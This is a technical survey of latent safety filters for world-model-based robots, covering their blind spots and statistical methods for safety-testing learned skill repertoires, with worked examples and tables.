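Most research on this problem concerns latent safety filters, which use a world model's embeddings to judge whether an action is safe. Nakamura and colleagues built one that kept a robot arm from spilling a bag of sweets. They used reinforcement learning, run entirely on the world model's predictions, to estimate the Hamilton–Jacobi value V for each embedding. When V falls too low, the filter replaces the policy's action with a safer one. In their tests, the filter cut safety violations by 63.6% compared with an unfiltered policy trained by imitation.

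A safety filter that takes over abruptly can stop the robot from finishing its task. In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025) instead change the action only as much as the safety condition requires. On a real robot arm, this raised the rate of safely completed tasks from 38% to 80%. They assume that the observation alone is enough to tell whether a failure has occurred.

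### An exact model that misses the danger

A filter can fail even when its world model makes no errors. Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, show this with a system that has only two coordinates, x and y. The controller's action u moves x directly, and y changes on its own:

ẋ = u, ẏ = x − a·y,

where the dots denote rates of change and a is a constant. The encoder keeps x and discards y, so φ(s) = x. The true safety margin depends on both:

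ℓ(s) = 1 − x − 0.5y,

and the system has failed when ℓ(s) is negative.

Let a be −1, so that y grows by itself. Two robots start at x = 0, the first with y = 0 and the second with y = 0.1. The controller keeps both at x = 0 by choosing u = 0.

| Time | Embedding of both | Action of both | True margin of the first | True margin of the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.95 |
| 2 s | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.63 |
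| 4 s | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1.73 |
| 6 s | 0 | 0 | 1 | −19.2 |

The second robot fails after about three seconds, and its margin then falls without limit. The rule ẋ = u is enough to predict every embedding perfectly, so the latent model's prediction error is zero for both robots. A filter that measures safety by 1 − x, the part of the margin it can compute, reads 1 throughout.

No monitor that works from embeddings and actions can detect the failure. The proof has five steps:

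1. Both robots start with the same embedding.
2. The controller receives only the embedding, so it chooses the same action for both.
3. The action alone determines how the embedding changes, so the two embeddings stay equal, and the two robots produce identical histories of embeddings and actions.
4. A monitor computes its verdict from this history, so it reaches the same verdict on both robots.
5. The first robot stays safe and the second fails, so the verdict is wrong for one of them.

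The proof holds regardless of the monitor's size, memory or training data. A monitor that made random decisions would raise the alarm with the same probability for both robots. The designer has to change what the encoder keeps, or give the monitor another source of information.

### When no amount of caution is enough

A filter that can't tell the two robots apart might still protect both by being cautious enough for the worse case. To do this, it needs a certificate, a function of the embedding that never exceeds the true safety margin of any state the robot can reach. In the example, no certificate exists, because the true margin at embedding 0 eventually falls below any number the function could assign. Mootz and colleagues identify three conditions that together cause this:

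- The embedding never reveals the discarded quantity, even through its later effects.
- The discarded quantity is unstable, so it grows unless something corrects it.
- The true safety margin falls without limit as the quantity grows.

If y affected the visible coordinate, so that ẋ = u + c·y, the designer could recover y as (ẋ − u)/c. However, a small c magnifies measurement errors. With c = 0.01, an error of 0.02 in the measured speed becomes an error of 2 in the estimate of y.

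If the margin were 1 − x − 0.5·tanh(y), the hidden coordinate y could never reduce it by more than 0.5, because tanh(y) stays below 1. The function 0.5 − x would then be a valid certificate, even though y would still be hidden and unstable.

On a physical robot, the harm from a fall or a spill usually has some limit, so the third condition seldom holds exactly. But a certificate can exist and still be useless. If the factor in the last example were 5 instead of 0.5, the certificate would be −4 − x, and the filter could allow only states where x ≤ −4, so a robot that works between 0 and 1 could do nothing.

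Mootz and colleagues also give a mechanical example, a pole balanced on a cart that must stay on a track. They use an encoder that keeps the pole's angle and angular speed but discards the cart's position and speed. Two runs with different cart positions and speeds then have identical embeddings and actions. One cart leaves the track after 1.8 seconds, and the other leaves at the opposite end after 9.0 seconds.

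### How training can discard the danger

Ordinary training can produce an encoder like this. *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* (Toso, LeCun and colleagues, 2026) studies world models that are trained to predict the next embedding instead of the next image. Training also spreads the embeddings out so the encoder can't map everything to the same point. Toso and colleagues prove that an encoder can satisfy both requirements perfectly while discarding every unstable part of the system, because the stable parts are enough to produce varied and predictable embeddings.

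One remedy is to train a second network to reconstruct the robot's actions from the first and last embeddings of a short sequence, so the encoder has to keep whatever the actions changed. On a simulated cart and pole, a standard feedback controller balanced the pole in none of ten trials with the usual training and in all ten with the remedy. But two planners that tested sequences of actions in the world model succeeded in at least nine of ten trials with either kind of training. The usual embeddings had therefore kept some information about the unstable motion, but not in a form the feedback controller could use.

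Training an encoder to reconstruct actions only helps it retain information that the actions influence. A fixed obstacle does not move when the robot acts, so this training does little to make the encoder record it.

### A guarantee with two margins

If the quantity that the embedding discards stays within bounds, a filter can still guarantee a minimum level of true safety. Let B(φ(s)) be the filter's barrier, a safety reading computed from the embedding. The filter limits how fast this reading can fall to α times its current value. With α = 4, a reading of 0.5 can fall by at most 2 per second, and a reading of 0.01 by at most 0.04 per second.

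The guarantee subtracts two margins from this reading. The first covers errors in the latent model and comes from Lutkus, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees*. Its size is

σ = Lγ/α,

where γ is the largest error in the predicted speed of the embedding and L is the most that the reading can change per unit of movement in the latent space. With L = 1, γ = 0.2 and α = 4, σ is 0.05. The worst model error could then push the reading down by 0.2 per second, but at a reading of −0.05 the filter requires it to rise by 0.2 per second. The two cancel, so the reading can't fall any further.

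Mootz and colleagues add a margin for what the encoder discards. For each fibre they choose a reference state and measure how far the true safety margin can fall below its value there. They call the largest such drop the fibre defect, D. If the reading never exceeds the true margin of the reference state, then

ℓ(s) ≥ B(φ(s)) − D ≥ −(σ + D),

with D in the last expression taken as the largest defect on any fibre the robot can reach.

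In the two-coordinate system, suppose x stays at 0.5 and y starts between −0.5 and 0.8. The latent model is exact, so σ is zero. The reading is 1 − x, or 0.5, and the reference state has y = 0. The table shows how the result depends on a, which is now positive and pulls y towards a stable level.

| a | Highest y reached or approached | Fibre defect | Filter's reading | Lowest true margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
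| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | −2 |

The hidden coordinate is stable in every row, but in the last two rows it still reaches levels at which the system fails, and the filter's reading never changes.

To turn the bound into a safety guarantee, the designer must make the filter keep its reading at or above the largest fibre defect, then check again that the robot can satisfy the barrier's condition at this stricter boundary. For linear systems that meet certain technical conditions, Mootz and colleagues show that the defect is finite exactly when the true safety margin doesn't depend on any hidden unstable motion. A designer can check this before training a policy.

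They also tested whether training could reduce the defect. On the cart and pole, they trained 30 plain encoders that compressed four physical measurements to two numbers, and another 30 with the added requirement that the cart's position be recoverable. The requirement reduced the median estimated defect from 0.803 to 0.032. With it, the bound guaranteed safety in some region for 29 of the 30 encoders. The bound gave no such guarantee for any of the 29 plain encoders tested, a count that excludes one whose cart left the track.

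The latent model's prediction error averaged 1.29 for the encoders with the extra requirement and 0.96 for the plain ones, so a designer who chose encoders by this error would have tended to pick the wrong kind. The experiment shows which encoders could support a guarantee, but not which ones made the robot safer, because it did not include a working safety filter and 59 of the 60 encoders kept the cart on the track anyway. The estimates came from a limited sample of states, and the encoders received exact physical measurements that a robot with only a camera would not have.

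### What a camera does not reveal

Sometimes the latent space does not record a danger because the observation never contained the information. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) reports tests of this problem on a real robot arm. In one task, the arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax exceeded 72°C. An ordinary colour camera shows some of the melting but not the temperature. The filter with only this camera failed to lift the pan in 17 of 20 trials, while a filter that also had an infrared camera lifted it every time.

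In the second task, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. The colour camera could show a spill, but could not show beforehand whether the bottle held any rice. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the world model with only the colour camera assigned a failure probability below 20% to more than half of the movements that caused a spill. With a touch sensor on the arm's finger, the model made this mistake only once.

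Kim and colleagues call the wax problem an estimation gap, because the robot can't tell whether it is safe now. They call the rice problem a prediction gap, because the robot can recognise a failure but not anticipate it. To detect an estimation gap, they measure how much of the uncertainty about the safety label the observation removes. For the wax, the colour image removed about 22% and the infrared image about 80%. Accuracy made the colour camera look much better, at 87% compared with 97% for infrared, because most examples were safe and a classifier could score well while missing many failures. For the rice, the colour image removed 96% of the uncertainty. This test can't detect a prediction gap, so they also compare the world model's forecasts with what happens later.

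They tried a different remedy for each gap. For the wax, they trained the world model to predict infrared images from colour images alone. The filter then lifted the pan in all 20 trials without an infrared camera. But the colour images contained no more information about temperature than before. The filter had learned that lifting the pan prevents overheating but not when to lift it, and it tended to lift earlier than necessary and at widely varying temperatures.

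For the rice, they used recorded spills to set the filter's threshold so that it would allow about 12% of spills. With the colour camera alone, the filter had to stop any movement with a predicted failure probability of 2% or more, whereas the threshold with the touch sensor was 24%.

| Bottle | Pours allowed with colour camera only | Pours allowed with touch sensor as well |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 14% | 14% |
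| Empty | 18% | 60% |

Both filters were about equally safe, but the one without the touch sensor rarely let the robot pour from the empty bottle, even though doing so was harmless. Its adjusted threshold made up for the missing information by blocking almost everything.

### Overconfidence outside the training data

A world model can also miss a visible hazard if its training data contained nothing like it. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives the example of a simulated car whose recordings never showed it entering a certain hazard. The world model predicted that if the car drove in, it would jump to a safe place elsewhere. The predicted embedding resembled those from the training data, so a check on that embedding alone would have found nothing unusual.

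Seo and colleagues therefore train several networks to predict the next embedding and measure how much the predictions differ for each combination of embedding and action. They treat a large difference as a failure, so the filter steers away from unfamiliar situations as well as known hazards. In a simulated task, a robot arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without toppling the stack.

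| Filter | Safe successes | Failures | Unfinished attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Ordinary latent filter | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| Filter that avoids unfamiliar situations | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| Filter that avoids every kind of uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% |

The last filter was also more cautious in response to ordinary randomness. This prevented only a few more failures and left more than a quarter of the attempts unfinished. In tests with a real robot arm playing Jenga, the researchers replayed 50 action sequences that had made the tower collapse. The tower collapsed less often with their filter than with the ordinary one.

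However, networks trained on the same data can all make the same mistake. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, simulated a car on a slippery patch that made it move 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. The networks' predictions still agreed, and the car crashed. Cao and Bansal's filter intervened in time. It instead compares each predicted embedding with the one computed from the next observation, and when the error grows, it considers a larger range of possible embeddings around the next prediction and acts on the least safe one.

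It would still miss the failure in the two-coordinate system. Every prediction there is correct, so no prediction error makes the filter more cautious, however far the hidden coordinate has drifted.

### Counting the safe actions a filter must refuse

The fibre defect requires a numerical safety margin for every physical state, but robot logs often record only whether an action turned out to be safe. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) proposes a measure called the overlap, which works with these safe or unsafe labels. It groups recorded transitions with similar embeddings and similar actions into cells. The overlap is the share of safe transitions that lie in a cell with at least one unsafe transition.

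Suppose a log contains seven safe and three unsafe transitions, and two encoders sort them as follows.

| Cell | First encoder | Second encoder |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 safe | 4 safe |
| B | 2 safe, 1 unsafe | 2 safe |
| C | 2 safe, 1 unsafe | 1 safe, 1 unsafe |
| D | 1 unsafe | 2 unsafe |

With the first encoder, four of the seven safe transitions share a cell with an unsafe one, so the overlap is 4/7, or 57%. With the second encoder, it is 1/7, or 14%. A filter that makes one decision per cell can reject all three unsafe transitions only by rejecting every cell that contains one. With the first encoder, it must reject cells B, C and D, which also contain four safe transitions. The overlap is the smallest share of safe transitions that such a filter can reject while rejecting every recorded unsafe transition.

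The overlap depends on the size of the cells, ranging from zero if every transition had its own cell to 100% if all ten shared one, so it is useful only for comparing encoders with equally fine cells. A real filter may also separate safe and unsafe transitions within a cell, so the overlap isn't a lower limit on its refusals.

### Three ways to add safety labels

Mootz and colleagues used the measure to compare three designs on a simulated ball that had to reach goals in a U-shaped maze. A block stood at a random place in each episode and appeared in the camera images but not in the measurements of the ball's position and speed. The first design trained a classifier on the embeddings of an unchanged world model. The second added the safety labels to the training of the world model itself. The third left the world model unchanged and used the safety labels to train a separate encoder for the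 filter alone.

The researchers set each filter's threshold to accept about 2% of hazards. They also tested 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in where the block stood, so that the same action was dangerous in one scene and safe in the other.

| Result | Classifier on the world model | Labels in the world model's training | Separate safety encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
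| Safe actions refused | 30% | 32% | 16% |
| Hazards due to the block accepted | 15% | 12% | 3% |
| Scene pairs judged correctly | 0% | 10% | 86% |
| Reachable goals reached | 39% | 32% | 72% |

The separate encoder was clearly better at detecting the block, and with its filter the ball reached as many goals as it did without one. The ball touched a wall in 6% of episodes, compared with 1% or less for the other two filters, but those filters stopped it before it reached most of its goals. With no filter, 37% of episodes ended against a wall and 11% against the block.

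The classifier on the world model accepted only about 2% of all hazards but 15% of those caused by the block. Most hazards involved the walls, which don't move, so the classifier could meet its overall limit by using the ball's position and speed. An average over hazards can therefore hide a hazard that the embedding doesn't record, much as an average over skills can hide a dangerous skill.

This world model had also learned to reconstruct the robot's actions, which Toso and colleagues proposed as a remedy for latent spaces that lose information about unstable motion. It still discarded information about the block, which the ball's actions could not move.

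The differences in refusals depend partly on how easily a classifier can learn from its inputs, and not only on the information in the embedding. A classifier that received the exact position of the block still refused 26% of safe actions, more than the filter with the separate encoder. The study covers only one environment, with a single training run for each of the two world models. The researchers also set the thresholds on random actions, which may differ from those a planner chooses.

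A separate encoder can recover information that the first encoder discarded, but only if the sensors recorded it. It could detect the block, which was in the images. A colour image does not show whether an opaque bottle is empty or full, so that task would still need a touch sensor or another way of checking the contents.

### Applying these findings to skill discovery

These studies concern world models and the safety filters and controllers that use them. None trained a set of skills with a discovery reward, so applying their findings to skill discovery is an inference. That inference holds wherever a constraint, guidance weight or policy depends on the embedding instead of the full state.

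COLLIE computes its guidance weight entirely from distances between embeddings, so if METRA's encoder discards posture, falling over at a given spot doesn't change the weight. A constraint that set I(s) with a classifier on φ(s) would have the same problem. When LSD and METRA choose a skill code for reaching a goal, they would likewise give the same code to a standing robot and a fallen one with the same embedding.

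The proof about monitors applies less directly to METRA, because it assumes that the controller receives only the embedding, and METRA's policy receives the full state. A standing robot and a fallen one with the same embedding may therefore take different actions, and a monitor that recorded those actions might detect the fall. COLLIE's weight doesn't use the actions, so it would still be the same for both robots.

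The inference does not hold where a safety critic receives the full state. Kim and colleagues, for example, give SASD's critic the physical state, so information that φ discards can still affect the penalty. URSA, the method in *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities*, also bases its safety cost on the state. But its policy trains on a world model's predictions, so it may get little practice at avoiding a danger that those predictions leave out.

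Even a critic with the full state has only the quantities that the simulator or the robot's sensors supply. If those do not include a pan's temperature, the critic has the same estimation gap as a filter with only a colour camera.

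## Testing a finished set of skills

A classifier or critic that missed a hazard during training will usually miss it again in a test. To find out whether the finished skills are safe, a tester needs a rule that doesn't depend on anything the robot learned, and enough trials to catch rare failures. A reasonable procedure has seven steps:

1. Fix the safety rule before the first trial, and compute it from the simulator's physical state or from separate sensors.
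2. Draw skill codes at random and record the violations under each one.
3. Search for the codes that cause the most violations.
4. Vary the starting states, and add sensor noise and delays.
5. Run skills one after another.
6. Run episodes longer than those used in training.
7. Train a controller on tasks whose reward ignores safety, and record which skills it chooses.

### Fixing the rule first

The rule sets how much violation counts as a failure, and the verdict can depend on that amount. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for buyers who can send observations to a robot's policy and receive actions but can't inspect the policy itself. An episode counts as a failure if the robot misses its goal or its total safety cost exceeds a budget.

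One policy, trained with a Lagrange multiplier, steered a simulated robot to a goal among hazards. With a cost budget of 100 per episode, the upper bound on its failure rate averaged 3.3% under small disturbances, within the permitted 5%. With a budget of 25, the bound averaged 47.5%. Training had also used a limit of 25, but only on the average cost, so many single episodes could exceed it. A tester who chose the budget after seeing these results could have passed or failed the policy, whereas a hard constraint fixes the budget at zero.

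### How many trials are enough

If a robot fails in a fraction p of trials, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the upper bound on the failure rate at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

After 300 trials without a violation, the 95% upper confidence bound on the violation rate is about 1% per trial. Lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a violation. Tests on physical robots often use far fewer trials. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, gives bounds of 13.9% after 20 clean trials and 5.8% after 50.

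If some trials fail, the tester needs more trials to support the same claim. GS and colleagues use the Clopper–Pearson bound, which is exact for any number of trials. The table lists the number of trials needed to show, with 90% confidence, that the failure rate is at most 5%.

| Failures observed | Trials needed | Observed failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 0% |
| 1 | 77 | 1.3% |
| 5 | 184 | 2.7% |
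| 20 | 538 | 3.7% |
| 100 | 2,275 | 4.4% |

A tester can start with a few trials and add more only while a pass still looks possible. This saves effort, but it also gives a bad robot extra chances to pass. A robot that fails 5% of the time has a 10% chance of getting through 45 trials without a failure. If the tester responds to a single failure by extending the test to 77 trials, and passes the robot if it doesn't fail again, its overall chance of passing rises to about 15%. The tester should therefore fix the number of trials beforehand or use a stricter bound at each stage.

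The formula also assumes independent trials. The 300 steps of one episode aren't 300 trials. If the policy and the simulator are deterministic, repeating a skill 300 times from the same start gives the same result every time, so it counts as one trial. *Physical AI* warns that trials on physical robots can be correlated if they share a setup or an operator, or if the robot runs continuously.

### Testing the average skill or every skill

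Suppose a tester draws 1,000 skill codes at random, runs each once and sees no violation. The average failure rate across the repertoire is then below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. But one clean trial of a particular skill shows only that its failure rate is below 95%, at the same confidence level. The test could also miss some dangerous skills altogether. If 0.2% of codes always lead to a fall, there is a 14% chance that the sample includes none of them.

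Many published tests are smaller than this. The safe state coverage test for DoDont used 48 skills. Even if none of them had entered a hazard, the upper bound on the average failure rate would have been 6%.

For a repertoire of 20 skills, the tester could run each one 300 times, or 6,000 trials in total. But each bound on a skill's failure rate has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, and with 20 bounds, the chance of at least one error is large enough to matter. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% among the skills. Each skill then needs about 600 clean trials to show a failure rate below 1%, or about 12,000 in total. For 1,000 skills, the total is nearly a million. A physical robot could not run that many trials, but a simulator that runs 16,000 robots in parallel, like the one Kim and colleagues used for SASD, could run them in 62 batches.

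When skill codes are continuous, the tester can only test groups of similar codes and must assume that similar codes produce similar behaviour. But a small change in the code may make a robot pass an obstacle on the other side, and a code between the two may send it into the obstacle.

### Searching for the worst skills

The simplest search has two stages. The tester runs 1,000 skills ten times each, then runs the worst 20 another 300 times each. The first stage has a 97% chance of catching a skill that fails 30% of the time, but only about a 10% chance of catching one that fails 1% of the time. The second stage has to use new trials because some skills look bad by chance. If all 1,000 skills had a true failure rate of 1%, about four would still fail at least twice in their first ten trials.

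Much rarer failures need a more directed search. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) searched for the starting conditions most likely to make an agent fail. One of their agents was a simulated humanoid that had to stay standing. After nearly 300,000 training episodes, it fell too rarely to provide enough falls to learn from. Weaker versions from earlier in training had fallen far more often, so the researchers used records from those versions to train a network that predicts the probability of a fall, given the starting pose and the stage of training.

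To find a failure, the program samples many starting poses, runs the finished agent from the pose with the highest predicted risk, and repeats with new samples until the agent falls. Among the five humanoid agents tested, the median agent fell about once in 110,000 random episodes, while the guided search found a fall in a median of 33. Random testing would have taken about three days, compared with six minutes for the search plus 70 minutes to train the predictor.

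They also compared 50 versions of the humanoid from different stages of training. After 500,000 episodes of random testing, 36 of the 50 had never fallen, so the test couldn't show which of them was the most reliable. Guided testing soon exposed the weaker ones.

Searching for risky poses makes falls more common than in normal use, so one fall in 33 searched episodes can't be taken as the robot's true fall rate. To estimate that rate, Uesato and colleagues test risky poses more often than they would normally occur and give each resulting fall proportionally less weight. If a pose is ten times as common in the test as in normal use, a fall from it counts as a tenth of a fall. For the humanoid, estimating the rate to within a factor of three with 95% reliability took 15,000 episodes with this method and 510,000 with random testing.

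The method relies on earlier versions of the agent failing in ways similar to the final version. If the predictor underrates the risk of some kind of failure, the search will rarely test for it, and the estimated failure rate will usually be too low. Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests alongside the search, which at worst doubles the amount of testing.

To apply this to a repertoire, the predictor would need the skill code as an input as well as the starting state. The training records may then be less useful, because in METRA the direction that a code stands for can change as the encoder learns. Old records can be wrong about the finished policy even without skill codes. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DreamTest*, reran 4,547 recorded test conditions with the final version of a parking agent. The agent succeeded in 71 conditions recorded as failures and failed in 20 recorded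 as successes. Any failure taken from the training logs therefore has to be rerun with the finished policy.

DreamTest trains a world model on the logs, uses it to predict how each test would unfold, and runs only the most promising tests in the simulator. With the same number of simulator runs, its best versions found between 22% and 79% more new failures than the best earlier methods on three tasks. But if the world model doesn't capture a hazard, DreamTest could rank the tests that would reveal it near the bottom. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) describes a method that instead spreads tests widely and, by default, prioritizes the edges of the range of conditions. This method was among the fastest of five at finding a first failure and produced the most varied tests.

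### Changing the starting conditions

A skill that is safe from its usual starting state may be unsafe from another, or with less accurate sensors. GS and colleagues added random noise to the measurements that their goal-reaching policy received. At the highest noise level, the share of episodes that exceeded the safety budget rose from 2% to 15%. The same level of noise in the robot's actions made almost no difference. On a driving task, a policy trained in the same way also became unreliable when its actions took effect a few steps late.

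When testing a set of skills, the most important starting states are those in which other skills end. *Adversarial Skill Chaining for Long-Horizon Robot Manipulation via Terminal State Regularization* (2021) notes that chains of skills often fail because one skill ends in a state that the next never encountered in training. Testing each skill alone can't reveal these failures.

*Diagnosing and Recovering from Observation-Space Shift at Long-Horizon Skill Seams* (2026) measures the effect in tests where a robot arm returns to its starting pose after each skill, but any objects it has moved stay where they are. Across the benchmark, the moved objects reduced success by an average of 45% after one change of skill and 51% after two. In the chains that failed worst, the skills had succeeded 79% of the time on their own. Putting the objects back wouldn't always help, because the next skill may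 need the change, such as an open drawer.

*Diagnosing Semantic Handoff Failures in Agent-Orchestrated Vision-Language-Action Skill Composition* (2026) likewise found that policies that did well alone stalled when they started from the state in which the previous skill had actually ended. These studies measured success rather than safety. A stalled robot may do no harm, but a robot in an unfamiliar state can also act dangerously, so a tester has to check for safety violations as well.

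This test is still needed despite a proof in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) that any sequence of skills is safe if each skill is optimal for an objective that penalises violations. The argument is that a violation happens at a single step, so a chain of safe segments can't contain one. But each segment has to be safe from the state in which the previous one ended, and a test from the usual starting states doesn't establish this. If a skill ends in an irrecoverable state, no next skill can be safe.

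### Running chains and longer episodes

*Demonstration-Free Skill Composition for Navigation and Manipulation* (2026) describes a training method that a tester could adapt. The method runs a skill many times, saves the full simulator state at the end of each successful run, and trains the next skill from those states. It then compares how often each skill succeeds in a chain and on its own. A safety test should also save the end states of unsuccessful runs, because a controller can switch skills at a bad moment.

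Twenty skills form 400 ordered pairs, counting a skill followed by itself, so testing each pair 300 times would take 120,000 trials. A first test that needs fewer trials starts every skill from a random sample of all the saved end states. The tester can then examine the pairs that cause violations. Longer chains still need testing because small errors can build up over several skills.

Longer episodes are less likely to be completed safely even if the risk per step stays constant, so the tester has to check whether safety declines more than that constant risk would explain. A robot that completes 97% of 300-step episodes safely should complete about 91% of 900-step episodes safely if its risk stays constant. If it completes only 80% safely, the risk is growing with time, perhaps because the robot is drifting into states it seldom saw in training. Kim and colleagues tested SASD with longer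 episodes and different switching rates, but they chose the skills at random.

Yang and Spaan (2023), in *CEM*, recommend making the test as long as the robot's intended task and summing safety costs without discounting, so that a late violation counts as much as an early one.

### Letting a controller choose

Random sampling also gives a poor estimate of risk if a controller often selects a dangerous skill. Suppose one skill code in 1,000 makes a robot jump across a gap, and the robot falls in 30% of attempts. If the other skills are safe, random sampling gives an average failure rate of 0.03%, low enough to pass most tests.

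Suppose a controller has to reach the other side. It earns 100 minus the number of steps, or nothing if the robot falls. Walking round takes 60 steps and earns 40. Jumping takes 20 steps and earns 80 when it works, which averages 56 once falls are counted. The controller will learn to jump every time, and the failure rate will rise from 0.03% to 30%. The test should therefore include some tasks in which crossing a hazard is a shortcut.

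A controller can also produce movements that none of the skills produces alone. In the navigation test in *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery*, the controller chose a new skill at every step, although each training episode had used a single skill code. A tester should try both rapid and slow switching, and repeat the single-skill tests on the codes the controller uses most.

The controller's reward should leave safety out, as it did in that test. In *COLLIE*'s controller test with HalfCheetah, the task score instead includes a penalty for flipping, so a high score could mean that the skills were safe, that the controller learned to avoid the unsafe ones, or that the robot reached its goals quickly enough to make up for some flips.

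### Scores that hide violations

Safe state coverage, the number of safe squares a robot visits minus the number of hazardous ones, can rank a more dangerous robot higher. A robot that visits 1,500 safe squares and 200 hazardous ones scores 1,300, while one that visits 1,250 safe squares and no hazardous ones scores 1,250. This ranking depends on weighting safe and hazardous squares equally. If each hazardous square subtracted 2 points instead of 1, the first robot would score 1,100 and rank below the second.

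The score also depends on the size of the hazard. If the only hazard is a pit that fills one square, a robot that visits 1,000 safe squares and falls into the pit in every episode scores 999. Counting squares does not measure how often the robot enters the hazard or how much harm results. Contact forces of 101 newtons and 1,000 newtons, for example, may occur in the same square and so count the same.

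The safe state ratio has the opposite weakness, since a robot that barely moves can score 100%. Reporting safety and task results separately can expose this. When GS and colleagues added sensor noise to a simulated car whose policy had no safety training, the share of unsafe episodes fell from 20% to 14%, but the share of episodes in which the car failed at its task rose from zero to 81%. A car that makes little progress probably meets fewer hazards, which would explain the drop in unsafe episodes.

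Results for the best skill can be just as misleading. On Ant North, where most of the plane is hazardous, *COLLIE* reports a score of 1,249 for METRA's best skill on a task that penalises entering the hazard, but an average of −1,897 across METRA's skills. A user who picks the best skill for one known task may care only about the best score, but a controller has access to all the skills, including those far below the average.

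### What to report

*Physical AI* recommends documenting the experimental conditions, failures, statistical methods and software versions, as well as the control rate, because changing it changes the system under test. For a set of skills, a safety report should also include:

- **The rule:** the definition of a violation, any budget, and when the tester fixed them.
- **Violations per skill:** the number of trials and failures for each skill or group of similar codes, with an upper bound on the failure rate.
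- **Violations per episode:** the share of episodes with at least one violation, the number of unsafe steps and the most severe violation, with separate figures for single skills, chains, longer episodes and controllers.
- **Violations during training:** the total from the first random action onwards, including any data collected to train a critic or safety layer.
- **The worst skill found:** its code, starting state and failure rate in fresh trials, and how many trials the search used.
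- **Diversity lost:** the reduction in distinguishable skills and in safe ground covered, compared with unconstrained training of the same length. If the unconstrained robot covers 1,500 safe squares and the constrained one 1,250, the loss is 17%. Hazardous squares don't count, because avoiding them is the purpose of the constraint.
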